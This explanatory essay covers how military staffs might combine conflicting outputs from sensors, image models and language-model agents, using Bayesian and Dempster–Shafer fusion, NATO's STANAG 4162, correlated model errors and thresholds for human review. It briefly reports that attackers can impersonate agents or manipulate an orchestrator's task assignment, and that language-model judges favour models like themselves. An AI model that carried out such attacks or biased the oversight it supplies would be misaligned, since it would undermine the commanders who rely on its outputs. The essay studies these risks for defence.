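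Both aircraft were now descending. With 29 seconds left before the collision, the controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it. He then told them the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, at 36,000 feet, but it was approaching from the left and already descending. When the Boeing's crew radioed with 13 seconds left that they were making a TCAS descent, the controller was busy with the Airbus again. TCAS had already commanded the Boeing to descend faster, and with eight seconds left it commanded the Tupolev to climb faster. The Tupolev's copilot repeated, "It says 'climb'". The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

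The BFU gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late for his instruction to ensure the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS command. According to the FAA account, the Tupolev's operations manual described correct execution of the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual clearly instructed the crew to follow TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but elsewhere told pilots to obey it even against a controller. Investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned.

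The fault extended beyond the two airlines to the international rules. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that these rules, set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, were ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had read them differently. ICAO then made the priority explicit. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

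### Why it can matter more that everyone follows the same rule

At Überlingen, the collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the same adviser, whether the controller or the onboard collision-avoidance system. The controller didn't tell the Boeing to change height, so its crew would have stayed at 36,000 feet if they had followed only him. The Tupolev, on the path it actually flew, would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

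| | Boeing follows the controller and stays level | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Tupolev passes below | Both descend and collide |
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Tupolev passes above | The aircraft move apart |

Only one of the four combinations ends in a collision, and it happened because the two crews followed different priority rules. Neither crew could tell which rule the other was following. TCAS had chosen its commands to the two aircraft to work together, and the Tupolev's descent was dangerous mainly because it undid that coordination.

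Military headquarters with different priority rules can end up working against each other, even when each follows its own rule correctly. Suppose one gives priority to live video, concludes that a building is a school and sends a patrol to move the children out. A neighbouring headquarters gives priority to the database, concludes that the building is a barracks and plans a strike. Under a common rule, both would act on the same assessment, and if it were wrong, there would be only one rule to correct. But a mistake in a common rule affects every unit that follows it. The case for a common rule is therefore strongest where units' actions directly affect each other and they have no time to talk.

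Which adviser takes priority still matters, because a rule that always favoured controllers would not have helped two crews whose controller had not noticed them. In a passage that the FAA reproduces, the investigators reasoned that a resolution advisory must have the highest priority because TCAS issues one only when other protections, such as the controller's, are not working well enough. Checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid the collision.

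None of this supports a general rule that machines should prevail. TCAS handles a narrow problem, in seconds, using measurements that both aircraft exchange, and it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. An image model that labels a compound has no partner system to coordinate with, and the officer may have an hour to decide. A staff could reasonably let a human analyst veto a "military" label but not a "civilian" one, which combines human priority with the cautious rule. That arrangement fails if the analyst has worse information than the model, just as the Zurich controller had worse information than TCAS when he reported the Boeing on the wrong side.

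### An orchestrator decides

The rules described so far set the priority in advance. An orchestrator, a language model that weighs the agents' outputs, can instead choose case by case. It may use the radar agent's output for one truck and the image agent's for the next. This flexibility is useful when nobody can foresee the conflicts, but it means there is no priority rule apart from how the model weighs the outputs each time.

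Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much an orchestrator helps. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks: financial analysis, web research, office work and crafting objects in the game Minecraft. Each model worked on each set in five arrangements, which gives 180 configurations. One arrangement used a single agent, and the other four used several agents that worked independently, debated with one another, reported to an orchestrator, or reported to an orchestrator and also exchanged messages. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same for all.

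The December 2025 paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. According to a later version of the paper, which covers six sets of tasks and 260 configurations, these factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, rather than the increase in wrong answers. The multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

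The success rates in the later version are more useful for choosing a design. A single agent completed 46.6% of the tasks, agents under an orchestrator 46.3% and independent agents 37.0%. The orchestrated teams did about as well as the single agent but took 27.7 reasoning turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. The independent agents were a weak baseline because the software joined their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.

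These averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, since separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, it cut the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The orchestrated team split these steps among three agents and used much of its budget on messages. Combining separate intelligence reports on a compound looks more like the financial work, while a sequence of strikes in which each depends on the last looks more like the crafting, although the Minecraft figures shouldn't be applied to a war plan.

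There is less evidence on conflict itself. Kim and colleagues counted logical contradictions, such as an agent both asserting and denying the same fact. The rate was 12% to 19% at baseline, 16.8% for independent agents and 9.1% with an orchestrator. An orchestrator can remove a contradiction by finding the error or by dropping the agent that was right, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The orchestrator's quality also mattered less than that of the agents it coordinated. In web research tests that mixed strong and weak models, teams with strong agents and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse.

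The same paper lists what an orchestrator's designers must decide: how it merges outputs, whether it can override the other agents, whether its memory carries over between rounds, and when it stops. A staff that wants to keep a priority rule in force could prevent the orchestrator from overriding the other agents.

Another way to limit an orchestrator is to put a person after it. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, propose this for Brazil's navy, army and air force. A coordinating agent would split a commander's request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems would have to pass a mandatory human-approval gate. The agents' freedom would depend on the kind of work:

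- In administrative work, they could query and consolidate non-sensitive data with the most autonomy.
- In strategic work, they could produce analyses and scenarios, and senior officers and the defence ministry would make the decisions.
- In operational work, they could propose courses of action, subject to the operational commander's approval.
- In tactical work, they could only issue alerts and suggestions, and people would directly control any effect on weapon systems.

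The design is conceptual and has no prototype yet. It has no rule for specialised agents that disagree, so the coordinating agent would presumably settle the disagreement before anything reached the gate. The person there would receive a chain of evidence with each recommendation, but this would help only if it included the evidence the coordinating agent rejected. Braga and colleagues also warn that attackers can impersonate one agent to another or manipulate how tasks are assigned, and they cite tests in which such attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against systems without adequate safeguards. An enemy who took over the coordinating agent would control every priority decision it made.

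### Whether the orchestrator takes over the officer's judgment

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that a final human decision does not solve the problem. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines language-model agents that combine battlefield data. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic does not claim that today's platforms already work this way, and notes that there is no public evidence of such an agent at the centre of Lattice, the command software made by the defence company Anduril. She expects such agents to come because they are good at the job.

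In one of her examples, radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures it at 38. An agent could recognise that the two sensors have different delays and viewing angles, and merge the readings into one vehicle instead of reporting two. Few officers would want to be consulted about that. But the same ability lets an agent compare a drone video of four vehicles with a patrol report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request that matches neither. The agent could then decide what the mismatch means, and a strike may depend on that kind of decision.

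Governments and experts disagree about what human judgment over weapons requires, but she argues that the person's judgment must at least be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. Why a force struck one target and not another depends heavily on how the data were selected and interpreted. If an agent does that work, it determines which evidence to use, when to look for more and when to refer a question to a person. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as its memory grows. The officer's judgment then explains little of the outcome, so she concludes that using such agents for data fusion in lethal operations is incompatible with the requirement for human judgment.

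One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent, and that international discussions already accept some human judgment before deployment. She agrees that a person need not decide every step. But an agent that rewrites its subgoals as circumstances change can move so far from what its developers and commanders intended that their intentions no longer explain the result.

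Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She takes this seriously, but thinks only another AI system could follow so many decisions at that speed. People would then be judging whether the supervising system was working properly, not whether the building is a school.

The objection closest to current practice is that a person still approves the strike. She answers that an officer who approves a strike based on what an agent selected is in the same position as a prosecutor who charges a man with murder on incomplete evidence. The police have told the prosecutor that someone like the man was near the scene and that he owns the right type of gun, but have left out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the wrongful charge.

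The analogy is strong when the agent hides the conflict but weaker when the officer can see it. If the file shows that one model labelled the compound civilian, why the agent set that label aside and where to find the image, the officer has the equivalent of the alibi video and can reject the recommendation. That check is feasible for one compound with an hour to review it, but not at 1,000 recommendations an hour, where her argument mostly holds. Commanders have also always relied on staff officers to filter evidence, but they can question those officers and hold them to account, while a language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

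Despite the word "incompatible", she regards a ban on these agents as unrealistic. She wants new methods of testing, limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, and less reliance on human approval as the main safeguard where it cannot work. She also recommends that a language model should not be able to interpret some parts of the orchestration. A priority rule in ordinary code would be one such part. If the code requires that this morning's video overrides last year's database entry, nothing in the orchestrator's memory can lead it to decide otherwise. People wrote that rule, and it can show why a compound stayed on the list or came off it. When no written rule covers a conflict, the code could send all the outputs to the officer instead of letting the orchestrator choose.

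## Combining outputs, and why agreement can mislead

The simplest way to combine outputs is a majority vote, which on average works well if the advisers' mistakes are unrelated. Each of the three image models in the earlier example labels 90% of military compounds and 20% of civilian ones "military". At least two of the three would give that label to 97% of military compounds and 10% of civilian ones. Among 20 military and 80 civilian compounds, the vote would therefore flag about 19 military and 8 civilian ones, while one model alone would flag 18 and 16.

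More voters would make the majority even more reliable. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of language models in competition mathematics, traces this idea to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

But a good average can hide bad results when the three models disagree. Of every 1,000 compounds in the area, about 125 would get two "military" labels and one "civilian" label, and about 77 of those would be civilian, so the majority would be wrong more often than right in these cases.

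### Weighing each output by its error rate

Bayesian combination accounts for how common military compounds are and how often each model errs. It starts from the prior odds, which are the odds that a compound is military before any model has examined it. With 20 military compounds to 80 civilian ones, the prior odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Each output then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the model gives that output for military compounds divided by how often it gives it for civilian ones. The ratio is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, for a "military" output and 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, for a "civilian" one.

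For two "military" outputs and one "civilian" output, the calculation is:

0.25 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 0.125 ≈ 0.63

Odds of 0.63 to 1 correspond to a 39% probability that the compound is military, so it is probably civilian even though two of the three models labelled it military. The "civilian" label counts for more than either "military" label because these models rarely label a military compound "civilian". Together the three outputs still favour "military" by about 2.5 to 1, but civilian compounds outnumber military ones by 4 to 1.

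The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, which is the share of compounds in the area that are military. If half were military, the same three labels would give a probability of 72%, and if only 5% were, they would give 12%. Someone has to estimate that share, and the estimate may be as out of date as any database entry.

If all three models return "military" and their errors are independent, the odds rise to about 22.8 and the probability to 96%. If the models share all their errors, the second and third outputs add no information, so the odds rise only to 1.125 and the probability to 53%. The officer would see the same three labels in both cases.

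Staff can also count the base rate more than once. Suppose each of the three models has already allowed for the 20% base rate of military compounds and reports a probability of 53% instead of only a label. Multiplying the three models' odds together would count the base rate three times and give 59%, far below the correct 96% for independent models. Before combining probabilities from language models, staff would need to know what base rate each model had assumed, and a language model may not have used a consistent one.

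### NATO's identification standard

NATO has a standard for this kind of calculation, STANAG 4162, whose full name is the Identification Data Combining Process. Command systems use it to work out whether an aircraft or ship on the screen is friendly, neutral or hostile. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018), written at Airbus, describes the process and reports that airborne reconnaissance systems and various naval and ground-based air defence systems already use it. It works in five steps:

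1. The software links a source's report to a track.
2. It looks up the report in a table that engineers prepared for that source. For each type of object, the table gives the probability that the source would make this report. The resulting row of numbers is a likelihood vector. For one of the image models, the "military" row would be 0.9 for a military compound and 0.2 for a civilian one.
3. It translates the vector into classes that all the sources can share, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each either civil or military. A source that can only tell fighters from freight aircraft contributes through a second table, which gives the proportion of each type within each class. Engineers can prepare other versions of this table for special conditions, such as a jammed radar.
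4. It multiplies the sources' vectors class by class, then applies the prior, which the standard calls the force mix ratio. The result is a probability for each class.
5. It proposes an identity, such as "neutral", "suspect" or "hostile", by using a loss table that gives the cost of each possible mistake. The software weights each cost by its probability and proposes the identity with the lowest expected loss.

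To illustrate the last step with invented figures, suppose that declaring a civilian compound hostile carries a loss of 100, declaring a military one neutral carries a loss of 20, and a correct identity carries none. If the probability that the compound is military is 39%, "hostile" has an expected loss of 61 and "neutral" one of about 8, so the software proposes "neutral". At 96%, the losses are about 4 and 19, so it proposes "hostile". At 53%, it proposes "neutral" again. The same three "military" labels would therefore lead to opposite proposals depending on whether the engineers had assumed independent errors (96%) or shared ones (53%).

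Different alert states have different loss tables. If a table for a time of tension raised the loss for missing a military compound from 20 to 100, the software would propose "hostile" at 53%, with the same evidence and probability as before. Commanders therefore influence the proposed identity when they approve the loss table, perhaps months before anyone films the compound.

Before multiplying, the software compares every pair of sources for conflicts, such as a class that is very likely according to one source and very unlikely according to another. It also measures the total difference between their vectors. After multiplying, it compares the combined evidence with the force mix ratio, because strong evidence for something nobody expected in the area may indicate an error. It shows the results to the operator.

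Units can exchange likelihood vectors as well as final identities. Bodenmüller points out that tactical data links such as Link 16 pass on only the final identity, so the receiving unit cannot assess the evidence behind it. A headquarters that received "hostile" from two ships might unknowingly count one sensor's report twice.

Stroscher and Schneider (2000), in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, described a prototype that used simulated and live data in a German air defence control centre. They had supported the standard's development, so they were not independent evaluators. They found that imprecise prior data caused no problem when the sensors were known and informative, but that sources giving inconsistent indications could cause problems. They say the software detects such cases reliably, but they give no error rates. They also warned that live data behave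 differently from what the specifications suggest.

Multiplying the vectors is valid only if the sources are conditionally independent. In the example, this means that when a compound is really civilian, one model mislabeling it does not make another model more likely to mislabel it. Stroscher and Schneider justify the multiplication with this assumption. But in Bodenmüller's account, the software also multiplies reports from several sensors of the same type, where shared errors are a particular risk.

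The 2009 edition of the standard, *STANAG 4162*, which NATO has since replaced, includes a chapter on fusion options for dependent sources, according to the contents list on Standards.ie. One simple option in any Bayesian system is to group sources that probably share errors and let each group contribute a single vector. For three image models trained on the same data, that would reduce the 96% to 53%. This would be too cautious if the models shared only some of their errors.

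### Dempster–Shafer theory and conflicting evidence

Bayesian methods require a prior, and staff may have no good basis for one. Dempster–Shafer theory instead lets an adviser leave part of its judgement open. Each adviser distributes a total weight of 1, its mass, over the possible answers and sets of answers. A model given a blurred image might assign 0.6 to "military", 0.1 to "civilian" and 0.3 to "either". Its *belief* in "military" is then 0.6, the mass that supports that answer, and the *plausibility* is 0.9, the mass that does not contradict it. If the image is useless, the model can put all its mass on "either", which leaves the other advisers' combined result unchanged.

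To combine two advisers, the software multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second. Each product goes to the answers the two sets share. For example, the product of "military" and "either" supports "military". "Military" and "civilian" share no answer, so their product becomes conflict mass. Dempster's rule, the usual method, then removes the conflict mass and scales up the remaining masses until they add up to 1.

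| | Military | Civilian | Either | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| Human analyst | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | – |
| Combined, with conflict kept | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.05 | removed |

The last row looks like mild support for "civilian". The row above it shows that the model's and the analyst's assessments largely conflict, which is more useful to an officer who has time to ask why.

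Removing the conflict distorts the result much more in an example from Lotfi Zadeh, which Farrell (2022) works through in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a migraine, the other is 99% sure that it is an allergy, and each gives the remaining 1% to a stroke. The stroke is the only diagnosis they share, with a mass of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the stroke certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

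The same could happen if one model gave 0.99 to "barracks", another gave 0.99 to "school", and each gave 0.01 to "ammunition store". The compound would enter the target list as an ammunition store with 100% confidence.

Farrell's remedy is the transferable belief model, a variant that keeps the 0.9999 as conflict. He interprets this conflict as belief that the true answer is something neither doctor considered. One of the doctors may also be wrong, or they may have examined different patients, so the 0.9999 indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. Farrell himself lists mistaken association, in which software attaches evidence to the wrong object, as a cause of conflict in targeting data.

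Even this variant can lose the warning at the last step, when it converts masses into probabilities for a decision by dividing by 1 minus the conflict mass. In Zadeh's example, this again gives stroke a probability of 100%. To preserve the warning, the software would have to report the conflict before that step or beside its result.

Farrell writes that Bayesian inference gives the same false certainty. With these numbers it does, because each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, which no later evidence can raise. If each doctor instead moved 0.1% from their own 99% diagnosis to the other's, the combined probability would be about 5% for the stroke and about 48% for each of the other two. Engineers can therefore avoid the worst result by never entering a zero for something that is merely unlikely. But the combined figures still wouldn't show that the doctors disagreed,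 because two doctors who were both unsure could also produce 48% each.

An Australian defence research note, *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), lists several other rules for combining masses and warns that they can give different results for the same evidence. It adds that some statisticians still dispute what the masses mean and that the computation grows quickly with the number of possible identities. Six identities make 64 sets. For a headquarters, the choice among these rules probably matters less than whether the screen displays the conflict. The screen should show the officer a high conflict mass as a separate result, since it is a reason to check the sources, the track and the list of possible answers.

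### How many independent advisers a group is worth

Shared errors are harder to detect, because the outputs agree and there is no conflict to report. A standard formula estimates how many independent advisers a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of advisers and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the advisers always err together. Five advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent advisers.

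*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the formula comes from the variance of an average. If each of *n* advisers is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the share who are right varies from case to case with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing the number of advisers by that amount.

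As more advisers join, the effective number of independent advisers approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand advisers would be worth fewer than two independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a related limit for voting. In its model of correlated errors, the majority's error rate never falls to zero, however many models vote.

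The table applies this to the three image models when they all return "military". It assumes that they act as a single model on some share of compounds and that their errors are independent on the rest. That share then equals the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of models | Probability that the compound is military |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 66% |
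| 1 | 1 | 53% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the models' errors triples the chance that a unanimous label is wrong, from about 4% to 13%. If the models split two to one, the chance that the majority label is wrong would still be 39%, because under this assumption they can only split on compounds where their errors are independent. Shared errors therefore make agreement less informative but leave disagreement as informative as before, which is a reason to review some unanimous outputs too.

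The average correlation between models' errors can also be misleading. Three models may fail independently on ordinary compounds and all fail on the few that an enemy has filled with decoys. The average correlation would be low, but on the compounds with decoys, agreement among the three models would be no better evidence than one model's output.

### Independent programs and faulty sensors

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voting component accepts the majority's output. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written independently at two universities. Ganssle, who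 edits the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*, reports that each version went through a million automated tests.

Each version was very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*). Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. They limited the conclusion to the one problem their programmers had solved, and later published a reply to supporters of the method who, they wrote, had described the experiment inaccurately. Voting may still be useful, but the result shows that nobody can calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its parts without first checking how often they fail together.

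According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026), N-version programming is becoming popular again because language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Twenty-seven programs from one language model would probably have more in common than 27 programs from different people.

In November 2014, a system for rejecting faulty sensor readings failed on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too high, the wings can stall, so the flight software lowers the nose. To guard against a faulty sensor, the software compares the three readings and discounts one that differs from the other two.

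Two of the sensors locked in the position for a climb after take-off, according to Grams Luftfartsblogg's *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors* (2015). Pen Test Partners, a security company, explains that both gave the same wrong reading, which left the working sensor in the minority. The software then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The crew stopped the descent at roughly 27,000 feet, after losing 4,000 feet in about a minute. The BFU found that normal sidestick movements could not cancel the stall protection until the crew had switched off two of the three air data units. The aircraft landed safely.

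Ice had also blocked two angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 that crashed off Perpignan in 2008, killing all seven people aboard. French investigators attributed the crash mainly to the pilots' improvised test procedures, but they also found that maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, according to AINonline's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010). Water from that one rinse froze at altitude inside both sensors, which were supposed to check each other.

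### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, much as identical sensors on one aircraft can. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared existing answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

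Models agreed more often in their errors when they came from the same company or shared an architecture, and also when they were more accurate. On the first set, two models from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. When one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, the pair agreed on errors about 5.5 points more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

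Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But the reason for the agreement makes little difference to an officer. If every model tends to label a walled yard with trucks "military", the third label adds little evidence to the first.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. If their errors were independent, two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by chance. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its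 group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice versions the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. An orchestrator that decides which agent is right could have the same bias. The study found a correlation but did not establish a cause, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

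Those models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same problem in newer ones. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

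Repeated runs do not remove this kind of error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated two sources of error in models' rough numerical estimates. The variation between runs of one model was almost uncorrelated, so averaging many runs removes it. But different models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, even after adjustments for extreme values. The models tended to overestimate or underestimate the same quantities, and more runs would only make the wrong average more precise.

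The closest evidence to the case of the three image models comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 models from eight families on questions about everyday images. Errors had a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Using a more detailed method than the formula above, Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the test, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. These numbers may not hold for drone video of a compound, where camouflage and decoys could make the correlation higher.

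Some evidence also supports voting. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found in experiments that the error correlation in committees of different models was low enough for voting to help in practice. The paper is about keeping outputs stable when someone changes the input, for example by hiding instructions in a text to manipulate a model. An attack designed for one model may fail on the others, so voting can protect against it even when the models share many ordinary mistakes.

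### Whether different vendors, data or sensors help

Buying models from different vendors is the easiest remedy, and the Pentagon already has several suppliers. This protects against faults in one vendor's model, such as a bad update, but does less to protect against errors the models share. With Bugaud's correlations, five models from one family would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent advisers, and five from different families to about 1.6. The small-model study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. Having different vendors is therefore weak evidence that models err independently.

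Adding a less accurate model may also reduce accuracy more than its independence improves it. Bugaud had the models in each family vote among themselves and then gave each family one vote, so that five related models could not dominate. On one test, this corrected 26% of the questions on which the majority had outvoted a correct best model, but it got some easier questions wrong that the majority had answered correctly. A version that gave stronger families more weight raised overall accuracy by 0.5 points on that test and lowered it by 0.6 points on another, where the largest family was also the best at reading text in images. Methods that also accounted for each family's quality improved accuracy on all three tests, mostly by less than one point.

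Changing a model's instructions takes even less effort. *Model Capability Dominates* describes an attempt to make one model's repeated answers less alike by prompting it to use different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The attempt failed, and the model's ability mattered much more than the variety of prompts.

Training models on different data addresses one cause of shared errors. If three companies train on the same labelled images, and those images include hundreds of walled barracks but few walled schools, all three models may learn to treat a wall as a military feature. Images from another region or source could correct that, but the differences have to be large enough to matter. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how programmers worked would do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together. A supplier's assurance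 that its data are "proprietary" doesn't show how much they overlap with another supplier's.

Different types of sensor probably offer the most independence, because they fail for different physical reasons. Cloud, for example, blocks a camera but not most radars. The NATO process's assumption of conditional independence is also easiest to defend for such combinations. However, this argument rests more on physics than on measured error correlations, and an enemy can deceive several types of sensor at once. A decoy truck with a metal body and a heater could fool a camera, a radar and an infrared sensor. Bodenmüller warns that ships' identification broadcasts are easy to fake. Different sensors also lose much of their independence if one language model interprets all their reports, or if every analyst starts from one old database entry.

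Measuring how much a remedy has helped requires running all the advisers on the same cases, with the correct answers known, and counting how often they are wrong together. With the three image models, independent errors would produce about 8 unanimous false alarms among 1,000 civilian compounds, and fully shared errors would produce 200. A test on 1,000 compounds would show the difference clearly, provided the compounds resembled those in the area and included attempts at deception.

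Such a test becomes impractical for very reliable systems. If two advisers each failed once in 100,000 cases and their errors were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion cases. For this reason, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Image models that mislabel one civilian compound in five fail often enough for their developers to measure the shared errors, and the developers should report these alongside each model's accuracy.

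## Calculating when a case should go to a person

A headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations an hour cannot have a person examine every one. Staff need a rule for choosing which cases a person sees, and they can derive one by weighing the harm mistakes would cause against the time and effort review would take. The method comes from early research on machines that recognise printed characters and other patterns.

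### Chow's rule

A classifier calculates a probability for each possible label and normally returns the most probable one. C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the best rule for a classifier that can also decline to answer. Under this rule, as Hellman and Raviv state it in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), the classifier declines whenever the probability of an error is greater than 1 − *t*, where *t* is a chosen threshold. How bad an error is compared with a refusal determines *t*.

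If an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of *c*, the expected loss from answering equals the probability of error. The classifier should therefore decline when that probability exceeds *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2 with two possible labels. The classifier then answers only if one label has a probability above 0.8, and it treats 0.88 and 0.96 the same.

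If *c* = 0.2 and the three image models make independent errors, three "military" labels give a 96% probability that the compound is military, so the software accepts the label. Two "military" labels and one "civilian" give a 39% probability, so the software declines to decide and sends the case to a person. One "military" label and two "civilian" give less than 2%, so it returns "civilian" without human review.

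A stricter threshold reduces errors but increases refusals. Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they are impossible to know exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which reports tests on images of the ground from several sensors, shows that the rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain estimation errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For the compounds, that could mean a stricter threshold for "military" than for "civilian".

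### A threshold based on harm, review quality and delay

Chow's rule gives each refusal a fixed penalty and leaves out how well the person then handles the case. A simple extension adds *r*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, acting on a wrong output causes a loss *L*, and each review causes a loss *c*, which includes the effect of the delay.

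Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the errors that the reviewer misses still cause an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, and the review itself adds *c*. Review is therefore cheaper when:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

The review threshold for *p* is *c* / (*L* × *r*). If an error is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and reviewers catch half of the errors, the threshold is 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%. If overloaded reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, the threshold rises to 10%. Chow's rule is the special case in which *L* is 1 and the reviewer catches every error.

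| Loss from an error, if a review costs 1 | Threshold when reviewers catch 50% of errors | Threshold when they catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 100% (review never pays) |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% |

The threshold falls as the possible harm rises, so no single percentage suits every decision. A wrong count of trucks might have a harm score of 10, and a strike on a school a score of 1,000 or far more. A platform that used a 5% threshold for everything would send too many truck counts to reviewers and too few strikes. The burden of review varies too. A ten-minute delay matters little for a fixed building, but a mobile missile launcher may move away in that time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own penalty for declining.

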